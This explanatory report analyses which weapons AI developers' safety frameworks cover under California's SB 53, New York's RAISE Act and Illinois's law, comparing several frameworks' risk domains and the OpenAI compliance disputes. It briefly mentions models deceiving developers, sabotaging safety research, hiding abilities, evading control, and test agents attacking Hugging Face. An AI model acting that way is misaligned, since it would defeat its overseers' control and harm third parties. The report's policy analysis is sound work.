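# Which Weapons AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Cover under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

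## The two state laws, the frameworks they require and the question about weapons

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's close counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe.

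Both laws also define catastrophic risk, and the only weapons in the definition are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The definition does not name conventional weapons, such as explosives, firearms, missiles and armed drones, or autonomous targeting, in which a machine selects or engages targets without a human decision on each one. This raises the questions of whether the frameworks go further than the definition and, if they do not, whether the law is the reason.

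### Who must publish a framework, and since when

Coverage depends on computing power and on money. The act (archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion). A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible uses, and an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the idea of a high compute threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

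Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes several concessions to the bill's opponents, including late amendments that raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

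This leaves few companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts then put only a few models above the compute threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and they expected other major developers to cross it soon. According to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as American and European deadlines approached. These fuller frameworks do not necessarily cover more types of weapons.

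New York took longer to settle its text. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that became law only on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, but is stricter in places. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework.

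No framework has yet been due under the RAISE Act, so all the evidence so far on how developers respond to the definition comes from SB 53. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the state had opened registration for large developers, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. New York won't provide much of an independent test later either, because its lawmakers adopted the same definition. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, but it doesn't require frameworks until January 2028, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

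### What a framework does

Safety frameworks are older than the laws that require them. METR proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its own that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

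Most of these policies work similarly. The developer names its risk domains, which are categories of harm such as CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Within a domain, it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. It then tests its models against the thresholds and bases its safeguards on the results.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards even while the model is still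 in development.

None of this applies to a weapon outside every risk domain, because the developer has set no level of model ability for that weapon and so has made no promise about what happens when a model reaches such a level.

SB 53 makes safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. A framework must describe the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models against theft, among other things. As Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, the law prescribes no standards or methods but holds a company to whatever it has written. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which helps anyone trying to work out why a list of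 risk domains has changed.

### Compliance frameworks and voluntary policies

Some developers now maintain both a compliance framework, which they publish to meet the legal duty, and a voluntary policy, which is a safety policy that no law requires. The two are easy to confuse, but their scope can differ.

Anthropic separated its legal framework from its voluntary policy most clearly. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation. The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would reflect what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or departs from it. OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness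 Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* itself adds that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk.

For weapons, compliance frameworks and voluntary policies differ partly in legal risk. A company that adds conventional explosives to its compliance framework may be making a promise that a state attorney general can enforce, while the same promise in a voluntary policy carries much less risk. So if a developer wanted to address conventional weapons and only the law's penalties held it back, its voluntary policy would be the place to look for them.

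### Three ways a weapon enters a developer's documents

A developer could, for example, treat explosives as a risk domain with a threshold. It would have to decide how much help with explosives is too much, test whether the model can give that much, and commit to safeguards if it can. The test works best on a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed, because refusals can otherwise hide what the model can do.

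A refusal test is simpler. The developer sends the ordinary model a batch of requests for bomb-making instructions and counts how often it declines. The score measures the model's behaviour but not its ability, since a very capable model can do well by declining every request. A bad score does not by itself trigger any commitment about release.

A developer can instead write a usage rule into its terms, such as one forbidding customers to use the model to make explosives. Unlike a threshold, which binds the developer, a usage rule binds the customer. This difference is important for autonomous targeting because a customer is usually the one who would connect a model to a weapon.

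SB 53's framework requirement concerns thresholds. Usage rules belong in the transparency report, a shorter document that every frontier developer, large or not, must publish with each new frontier model. The report must state any generally applicable restrictions on use, but the company decides whether to have restrictions on weapons at all. SB 53 doesn't assign refusal tests to either document. They tend to appear in system cards, the technical documents that developers release alongside a model, and SB 53 lets a developer use its system card as the transparency report. A result on explosives can therefore appear in the same document as the legally required material, even though the law doesn't require it.

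Two people can truthfully give opposite answers about whether a company addresses conventional weapons if one checks its terms and the other checks its safety framework. The terms may ban weapons design even though the framework sets no threshold for conventional weapons.

### Four explanations for a narrow list

If a developer's risk domains include CBRN weapons but no other weapons, there are at least four possible explanations. Under each one, we would expect different things in documents from before and after SB 53.

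A company policy from mid-2025 was written before SB 53 became law, but it may already reflect that bill or its predecessor. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the legislature passed his earlier, stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 before Newsom vetoed it. Policies from 2023 are better evidence of what developers did without prompting from California.

**Anchoring** is the explanation that the legal definition caused developers to narrow their lists of weapons or to keep them narrow. SB 53 doesn't forbid a longer list, so the effect would have to come from incentives. Each added domain means more testing and another enforceable promise, with no legal benefit to the developer. If the law made lists narrower, documents from before it should include weapons that later ones drop, and developers might cite the statute in their published justifications. The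 new frameworks would probably also use the statute's phrases, but that is weak evidence on its own, since any lawyer drafting a compliance document would borrow them. If the law only kept lists narrow, the effect is much harder to detect, because the documents would look the same before and after. Evidence would have to come from signs of the expansion that the law prevented, such as an abandoned draft, or a longer list at a developer the law doesn't cover.

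**Mirroring** is the reverse explanation, that legislators wrote down a list developers already used. If so, company policies from before the bill should already contain the narrow list, and SB 53 should have changed it little. Some statements suggest that the laws copied industry practice, but they concern the practice of having a framework, which legislators could copy without copying anybody's list of weapons. Both legislatures declared that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic (2025), endorsing SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other companies already followed. CSIS found that the bills which became law were the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice". The lists themselves match only loosely. METR counts automated AI research among the three most common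 concerns in company policies, but the legal definition has no separate entry for it.

Perhaps the companies and the state both drew on an earlier source, and neither copied the other. OpenAI credits METR's original proposal in its governance framework, and California's legislators had expert reviews available. If this explanation is right, researchers and governments should have been using the same short list first, and the companies and the state should have adopted both the list and the reasons for its omissions. After SB 53, lists should change when expert opinion does, whatever the legal timetable. A footnote in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis gives an example of such a reason. It notes that the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, which are typically narrow systems developed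 for that purpose. That reasoning could have kept autonomous targeting out of both the law and the company policies. However, the review dates from January 2025, too late to have shaped the first company policies, so at most it passed on an older view.

Developers may also be responding to **another law**. The EU Code of Practice, a 2025 code that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act, names four risks to assess, and CBRN weapons are again the only weapons among them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Policies based on either the Code or SB 53 would leave out conventional weapons, so that omission can't show which one developers followed. Harmful manipulation can help distinguish them because it is in the Code but not in SB 53. If developers were following the Code, harmful manipulation and the European term "systemic risk" should be rare in policies from before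 the Code and common in later ones. Revisions should also cluster more around August 2025, when the European duties began, and August 2026, when enforcement began, than around 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

These explanations are compatible because they concern different times. Researchers' proposals may have shaped the first company policies, legislators may have borrowed from both, and the statute may since have made the borrowed list harder to expand. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it welcomed the fact that developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments. In that account, the law sets a minimum for what developers do. Anchoring requires the law to hold them back from doing more as well. If the list was already narrow in 2023, its narrowness did not originate with the law, but the law could still help keep it narrow.

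## What the legal definition requires a framework to cover

SB 53 can discourage developers from covering more weapons than it requires only if doing so has some disadvantage for them. Section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code limits what a framework must cover by defining catastrophic risk. To meet the definition, a risk must involve enough harm, follow one of the listed pathways and fall outside every exclusion.

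### The definition, part by part

In the text that AGORA archives, the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Using a model's help to bomb six cities on different days, killing ten people in each, would probably fall short of this threshold, because the bombings look like six incidents. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.

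The definition covers risks, so the duty applies before any harm occurs. A framework must deal with any "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on this scale. The act defines neither phrase, which leaves a developer some room to decide that a danger is too remote to address.

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

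- giving "expert-level assistance" in the creation or release of a CBRN weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the entry on expert-level assistance mentions weapons, so the type of weapon matters only when a model helps a person who then uses the weapon. If a model acts without human supervision and does what would be murder if a person did it, it meets the definition whether it uses a nerve agent, a rifle or a car.

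The definition excludes some risks that pass these tests. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution wasn't material.

Two of these exclusions matter a good deal for conventional weapons. Much information about explosives was public long before language models existed, so the exclusion for public information would still exclude part of the risk even if legislators added explosives to the list. The exclusion for the federal government covers lawful use by the US military, an obvious candidate to connect a model to weapons. Another clause says the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body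 and a frontier developer.

### Four attacks that each kill 60 people

Each attack below kills more than 50 people in one incident, so all of them meet the severity test. Any difference in their legal treatment comes from the pathways.

| Attack | Listed pathway |
|---|---|
| A person releases a nerve agent after expert-level help from a model | Help with a CBRN weapon |
| A person builds and detonates a vehicle bomb with a model's help | None |
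| People run a drone attack using targeting software that a model wrote | None |
| A model directs armed drones with no human supervision | Unsupervised serious crime (arguable) |

The nerve agent attack clearly involves a weapon the definition covers, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. The developer could still argue that the help fell short of expert level, or that the attacker could have found much the same information elsewhere.

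The vehicle bomb is not a CBRN weapon, even though it kills as many people and the model's help may have been just as good. Explosives are chemicals, but a chemical weapon in the ordinary sense harms people through toxicity, not blast. A lawyer would also struggle to argue that the bomb is covered as an unsupervised crime. The argument would be that a human who knowingly helped a bomber could be guilty of murder as an accomplice, and that courts must construe the act "liberally". But if helping a killer were enough, help with a nerve agent would already count as murder, and the legislature would have had little reason to list CBRN assistance separately. The developer could also reply that the person asking for help was supervising the model.

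In the attack with model-written software, people choose the targets and run the operation, so humans supervise it throughout. If the software instead picked its targets after launch without anyone's approval, that would be autonomous targeting, but the definition still might not cover it. The definition requires a *frontier model* to engage in the conduct, and here a much smaller program does so after the model has finished writing it.

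An attack in which an unsupervised model directs armed drones at 60 people seems to fit the definition, because a human who did the same would ordinarily be committing murder. But murder depends on state of mind, and the statute doesn't specify what state of mind to attribute to the hypothetical human. It is therefore unclear whether the attack would count as murder if the model had mistaken a wedding for a military convoy. A developer could also argue that there was meaningful human oversight, since somebody presumably armed the drones and gave the model a goal. Some killing in war is also lawful, and so isn't murder. If the model had evaded its user's control in order to attack, that alone would satisfy the definition, and none of these difficulties would arise.

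The nerve agent and bomb examples differ only in the weapon, and the two drone attacks differ in whether a human directs them. So a developer that does only what the definition requires must consider what its model might do with conventional weapons on its own, but can ignore what the model might help a person do with them. It can meet that requirement through a general risk domain such as loss of control, without mentioning drones or explosives.

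### The same definition in New York and Illinois

New York's amended text repeats California's definition almost word for word, including all the exclusions, and differs mainly in writing the numbers out in words. All four attacks therefore get the same result under both laws. The bill that the New York State Senate publishes repealed the entire article that the legislature passed in 2025 and replaced it with a new one.

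Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) has the same severity test, pathways and exclusions as California's law. *Show Your Work* (2026), a summary of the signed law by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the same three kinds of conduct but refers only to "weapons assistance", without specifying which weapons.

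The main new requirement in Illinois is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This duty and the framework duty both start on 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national compliance standard. Illinois will therefore be no better than New York as a test of the definition's influence.

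### The definition as a minimum

None of these laws forbids a developer from covering more than it requires. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", but a framework could also include a threshold for help with explosives.

Parts of the act could lead to wider coverage. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose about each new model. A framework must also describe how the developer incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the industry agreed that models should be tested for whether they can help with explosives, a developer would arguably have to explain its approach to those tests.

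At least one compliance framework already goes beyond the California definition, though not on weapons. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has four risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the category from the EU Code of Practice that SB 53 lacks, and California's penalties evidently did not stop OpenAI from including it. This is some evidence that the penalties do not strongly deter developers from covering more than SB 53 requires. The evidence is limited because the Code calls for covering manipulation, while neither the Code nor the state laws push a developer to include explosives.

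### The case that the law discourages broader promises

A cautious company lawyer might still advise against the extra threshold. The company must comply with its published framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under that framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report a breach to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will compare the company's conduct with its own standards.

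Removing the threshold later would also require the developer to publish a justification, as any material change does. If all these duties apply to a threshold for explosives, adding one gives the developer several new ways to break the law, while leaving it out adds none.

The risk to a developer depends on the size of the penalties and the chance of facing them. California's law defines a large frontier developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but only the Attorney General can sue for them.

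Detection of violations is uncertain too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argued that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. However, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September 2026 and said the Attorney General's office was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law.

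### The accusations against OpenAI

An early dispute over SB 53 shows how a published commitment can become a legal problem. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

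The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release, and argued that SB 53 had made the commitment binding.

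OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber ability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged from indirect tests and internal experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

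California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. The episode is a mild warning to developers considering whether to promise more. Outsiders compared the company's conduct with its framework within days of a release, and loose drafting made the dispute worse, but the visible consequence was bad publicity. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

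The February dispute was about cyberattacks and models that evade control. The legal definition covers both, so the dispute can't show what would happen if a company broke a promise about explosives.

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations, this time of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which commits the company to placing each new model in a risk tier from one to three in each of the framework's four categories. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead published assessments under its Preparedness Framework, and again said it was confident in its compliance.

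The watchdog was mainly concerned about the missing tier for loss of control. The tier for harmful manipulation was also missing, but no pathway in SB 53 mentions manipulation. If the state sought a penalty for omitting the manipulation tier, a court might have to decide whether the state can penalize a company under SB 53 for breaking a promise the law didn't require it to make.

### Whether the penalties reach promises about other weapons

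The act can be read in two ways. It penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and it defines such a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. On the narrow reading, a promise to test whether a model helps with vehicle bombs would fall outside the framework because it doesn't address a catastrophic risk, even if the company published it in the same document.

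On the broad reading, the framework is whatever the company published under that name. A company that included a threshold for explosives in its published framework could hardly tell a court that the threshold was never part of it. The duty to construe the act liberally supports this reading. The ban on misleading statements about compliance may also support it, if the company falsely claimed to have followed the whole document.

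The narrow reading seems to fit the words better, because the broad one would give the act's definition of a framework very little effect. But companies must decide what to promise before any court rules on which reading is correct, and that uncertainty alone could discourage some promises.

Moving such promises to a voluntary policy lowers the risk under SB 53 but doesn't remove all legal risk. For example, in November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI after AI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, in July. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

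The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. If the state wins on the claim about misleading the public, a company could also be held liable for a false assurance about explosives in a voluntary policy or a blog post. The legal risk of promising more than SB 53 requires would then come partly from ordinary business law, which applied to AI developers before SB 53 existed. SB 53 probably adds to that risk, but its fines are modest and its reach beyond the definition is uncertain, so it is unlikely to be the only reason developers leave conventional weapons out of their frameworks.

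### Who reviews the definition

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what those developers have to address. The legislature can amend that definition at any time, but no official is required to review regularly whether its list of weapons is still right.

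New York's review is wider than California's. From 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to the whole article, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois Senate's version has a similar provision from 2029. An official proposal to add conventional weapons is therefore more likely to come from New York or Illinois than from California's annual review.

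Officials may also lack the evidence to make such a proposal. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which cover harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and some kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The vehicle bomb fits none of these unless the bomber used stolen weights. Otherwise, SB 53 would not require a developer that learned its model was used in the bombing to tell the state, and California's yearly incident summaries, which begin in 2027, would probably omit it.

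## What the current frameworks say about weapons

The frameworks that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI published in the first half of 2026 set no threshold for a model's help with conventional weapons. Anthropic's description of its framework mentions no such threshold either. Meta's framework comes closest, describing a scenario in which a model uses swarms of commercial drones to injure or kill people, but Meta has not yet committed to test its models for that ability. OpenAI and Meta also set no threshold specific to nuclear or radiological weapons, which SB 53 does list.

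### The documents and the search

The comparison uses the full texts of five frameworks: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) from February, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from 30 June. The OpenAI and Microsoft frameworks are separate documents with the same title.

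The method is to list the risk domains in each text and then search for words that would probably appear in a framework covering other weapons: explosive, munition, conventional, missile, ballistic, drone, firearm, targeting, autonomous weapon, mass violence and terrorism. Each match needs to be read in context because some of these words also have harmless meanings. "Targeting", for example, can refer to advertising.

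Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a web page about its safety practices that was last updated in July 2026, lists the domains of the company's Frontier Compliance Framework as cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement listed the same domains except harmful manipulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described similar risks and called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53. None of these accounts lists a domain for conventional weapons, but the framework may still mention them in passing.

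In December 2025, METR counted Amazon and NVIDIA among twelve companies that had published a safety policy. That count predates SB 53's entry into force and doesn't show what either company's current framework covers, so the table omits both.

| Developer and version | Risk domains | Conventional weapons or autonomous targeting | Link to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, domains as of July 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; AI sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Not among the domains | Anthropic names it as its SB 53 framework |
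| Google, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | None | Only a footnote link to Anthropic's SB 53 page |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Drone swarms, as an emerging risk without a threshold | Not named |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | CBRN; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None | Screens every model that SB 53 covers |
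| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | None; "ballistics" appears as a barrier to nuclear weapons | OpenAI names it as its SB 53 framework |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None; "large-scale violence" appears in a statement of aims | Not named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI plainly identify a document as the one SB 53 requires. Microsoft comes close, since it runs its first round of tests on any model within the scope of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act, and in its change log it presents the February revision as an update following those rules. Google, Meta and xAI don't connect their frameworks to SB 53, but those frameworks may still be the ones it requires, since a framework doesn't have to mention the law by name.

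Some of these texts may already be out of date, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each plan to review their frameworks at least once a year. Microsoft's next review is due by February 2027.

### Matches that have nothing to do with conventional weapons

OpenAI mentions ballistics once, in a passage about why nuclear weapons are hard to build. The passage lists ballistics with fissile material and specialized equipment as physical barriers, and OpenAI makes no commitment about missiles there. A model that became good at designing missiles would weaken one of the barriers OpenAI relies on, but none of OpenAI's risk tiers (its name for capability thresholds) covers that ability.

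Under a heading on CBRN risks, xAI says one of its aims is to prevent the use of its models for "weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence". This is its closest reference to "mass violence". xAI does not explain how it would measure a model's contribution to violence by non-CBRN means.

xAI's wording could arguably be read to cover ordinary bombs. xAI promises heightened safeguards when a user shows intent to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, "including CBRN agents", but it doesn't define "weapons of mass destruction". US federal criminal law defines the term broadly enough to include ordinary bombs, and prosecutors used that definition against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. If xAI's term has the same meaning, its promise covers the vehicle bomb that SB 53 leaves out. But the safeguards are mostly refusals and filters, so xAI would still not have stated a level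 of model capability with explosives that requires it to do more.

The word "targeting" appears in two of the frameworks. Google uses it for safeguards aimed at a dangerous capability, and Meta uses it for online scammers choosing victims. The nearest phrase in Microsoft's framework is "target identification", part of a threshold for cyberattacks.

The frameworks' lists of domains are better evidence of what they cover than missing words are, because a company may describe a topic in other terms. None of the five texts contains "terrorism", for example, but the companies classify attackers by skill or resources, not motive. Meta writes of small cells with low or moderate skill, and Google of "low to medium resourced actors", even where the obvious example is a terrorist group. Google's framework also never uses the word "weapon" and refers to CBRN "threats" throughout.

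The domains cover conventional equipment only when it is used to deliver a CBRN weapon. Microsoft's higher thresholds concern models that help "develop and deliver" a CBRN threat, and OpenAI's CBRN category includes the release and distribution of such weapons. The domains would therefore cover help with modifying a drone to spray a nerve agent, but not to drop grenades.

### Meta's drone scenario

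Meta discusses drones in a section on emerging risks, under the label "physical autonomy". The sample outcome is large-scale death, injury or property damage from the operation of physical systems. In the sample scenario, someone uses a model to automate machinery, such as swarms of commercial drones, and injure or kill people "significantly more easily than human operators" could. Meta also worries that a model running a water treatment plant or power grid could act maliciously or be manipulated by an attacker.

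Meta's framework considers a model that directs armed drones unsupervised. To do this, the model would have to control physical devices after a human has given the first instruction, but with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 53 uses exactly those words for its pathway on unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, which only arguably covers the drone case. Meta doesn't name the law, but its wording seems to come from the statute or a document that copied it.

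Meta sketches how it might test for this. It would first test in a simple simulation whether the model can fly a drone from down the street into a house and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model could neither do this nor write software to do it, it probably couldn't do it in the real world either, so Meta could rule out the risk. If the model managed moderately difficult tasks in simulation, Meta might move on to a controlled test with real equipment. Meta would use publicly available supporting software in these tests. It assumes that anyone with much better private software could also build a specialized model, and so wouldn't need Meta's.

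The test would also give some indication of whether a model could write targeting software for attacks run by humans. A model that can write a program to find a particular sofa could presumably help write one to find a particular car. But Meta's scenario requires an absence of human supervision, so it would not cover an attack in which people choose the targets and use the model's software.

Meta's treatment of the drone scenario is only a proposal for now. Meta writes that methods for evaluating emerging risks are "too nascent" to include in the framework itself, so it has set no threshold for the scenario and has not committed to withholding a model. It mentions monitoring for attempts to control physical systems as "a potential pathway" to reducing the risk.

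Meta's sorting of risks suggests that it did not simply follow SB 53's list of weapons. If it had, it would have put nuclear and radiological weapons, which are on the list, in the framework and had no reason to discuss drones, which are not. Instead, it put all three in the same section on emerging risks. Meta's stated concern is whether a risk is understood well enough to test. That could be a convenient excuse for promising less, but Meta applies it to both listed and unlisted weapons.

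### Listed weapons without thresholds

The only weapons domain in Meta's framework is "Chemical & Biological". Meta argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is obtaining the materials rather than the expert information a model could provide. It plans to keep consulting specialists about "whether and how" to test for nuclear and radiological risk.

OpenAI includes all four kinds of weapon in the name and definition of its CBRN domain, but the thresholds are narrower. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can help a novice create "known biological or chemical threats". It reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The first Tier 3 criterion doesn't specify a type of weapon, so it might cover a new radiological device, but OpenAI's example is a biological agent.

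OpenAI gives more reasons than Meta. It says that the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified, that the physical barriers are high, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also says it will continue to develop threat models, which describe how an attack might happen, and to consult national security officials.

These arguments are decent for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological ones. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, which could come from hospital or industrial equipment, and it requires no fissile material or missile. Building one does require knowledge of explosives, so a thorough assessment of radiological risk would have to consider some of the same abilities as an assessment of conventional bombs. OpenAI and Meta set no specific threshold for radiological weapons, the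 part of the statutory list closest to conventional weapons.

It isn't clear that this breaks the law. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and a developer could argue that a model's help is immaterial when the attacker still lacks the uranium. OpenAI has made a similar argument in writing. But it also says its framework covers catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA", an abbreviation of SB 53's full name, so a court might hold OpenAI to the full definition regardless of how it wrote the tiers.

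OpenAI's wording also differs from the statute on injuries. Its examples of severe harm include more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage, whereas SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the legal threshold but not the number of deaths OpenAI gives. That number is an example, so the difference probably reflects loose drafting rather than an attempt to exclude such attacks.

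Microsoft and Google set thresholds for CBRN threats as a group, so neither excludes a listed weapon by name. Microsoft's thresholds depend on who the model helps. For instance, Microsoft rates a model "High" risk if it gives meaningful help with a known CBRN threat to someone with a general scientific or technical education. Google's threshold depends on whether a model's help in certain "reference scenarios" would add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't publish the scenarios or a number for severe harm, so readers can't tell whether any scenario involves a dirty bomb, or whether 60 deaths would count as severe.

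xAI's framework is less specific than its list of domains suggests. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but the document doesn't set out any tiers, so it gives no capability threshold for a nerve agent or a bomb.

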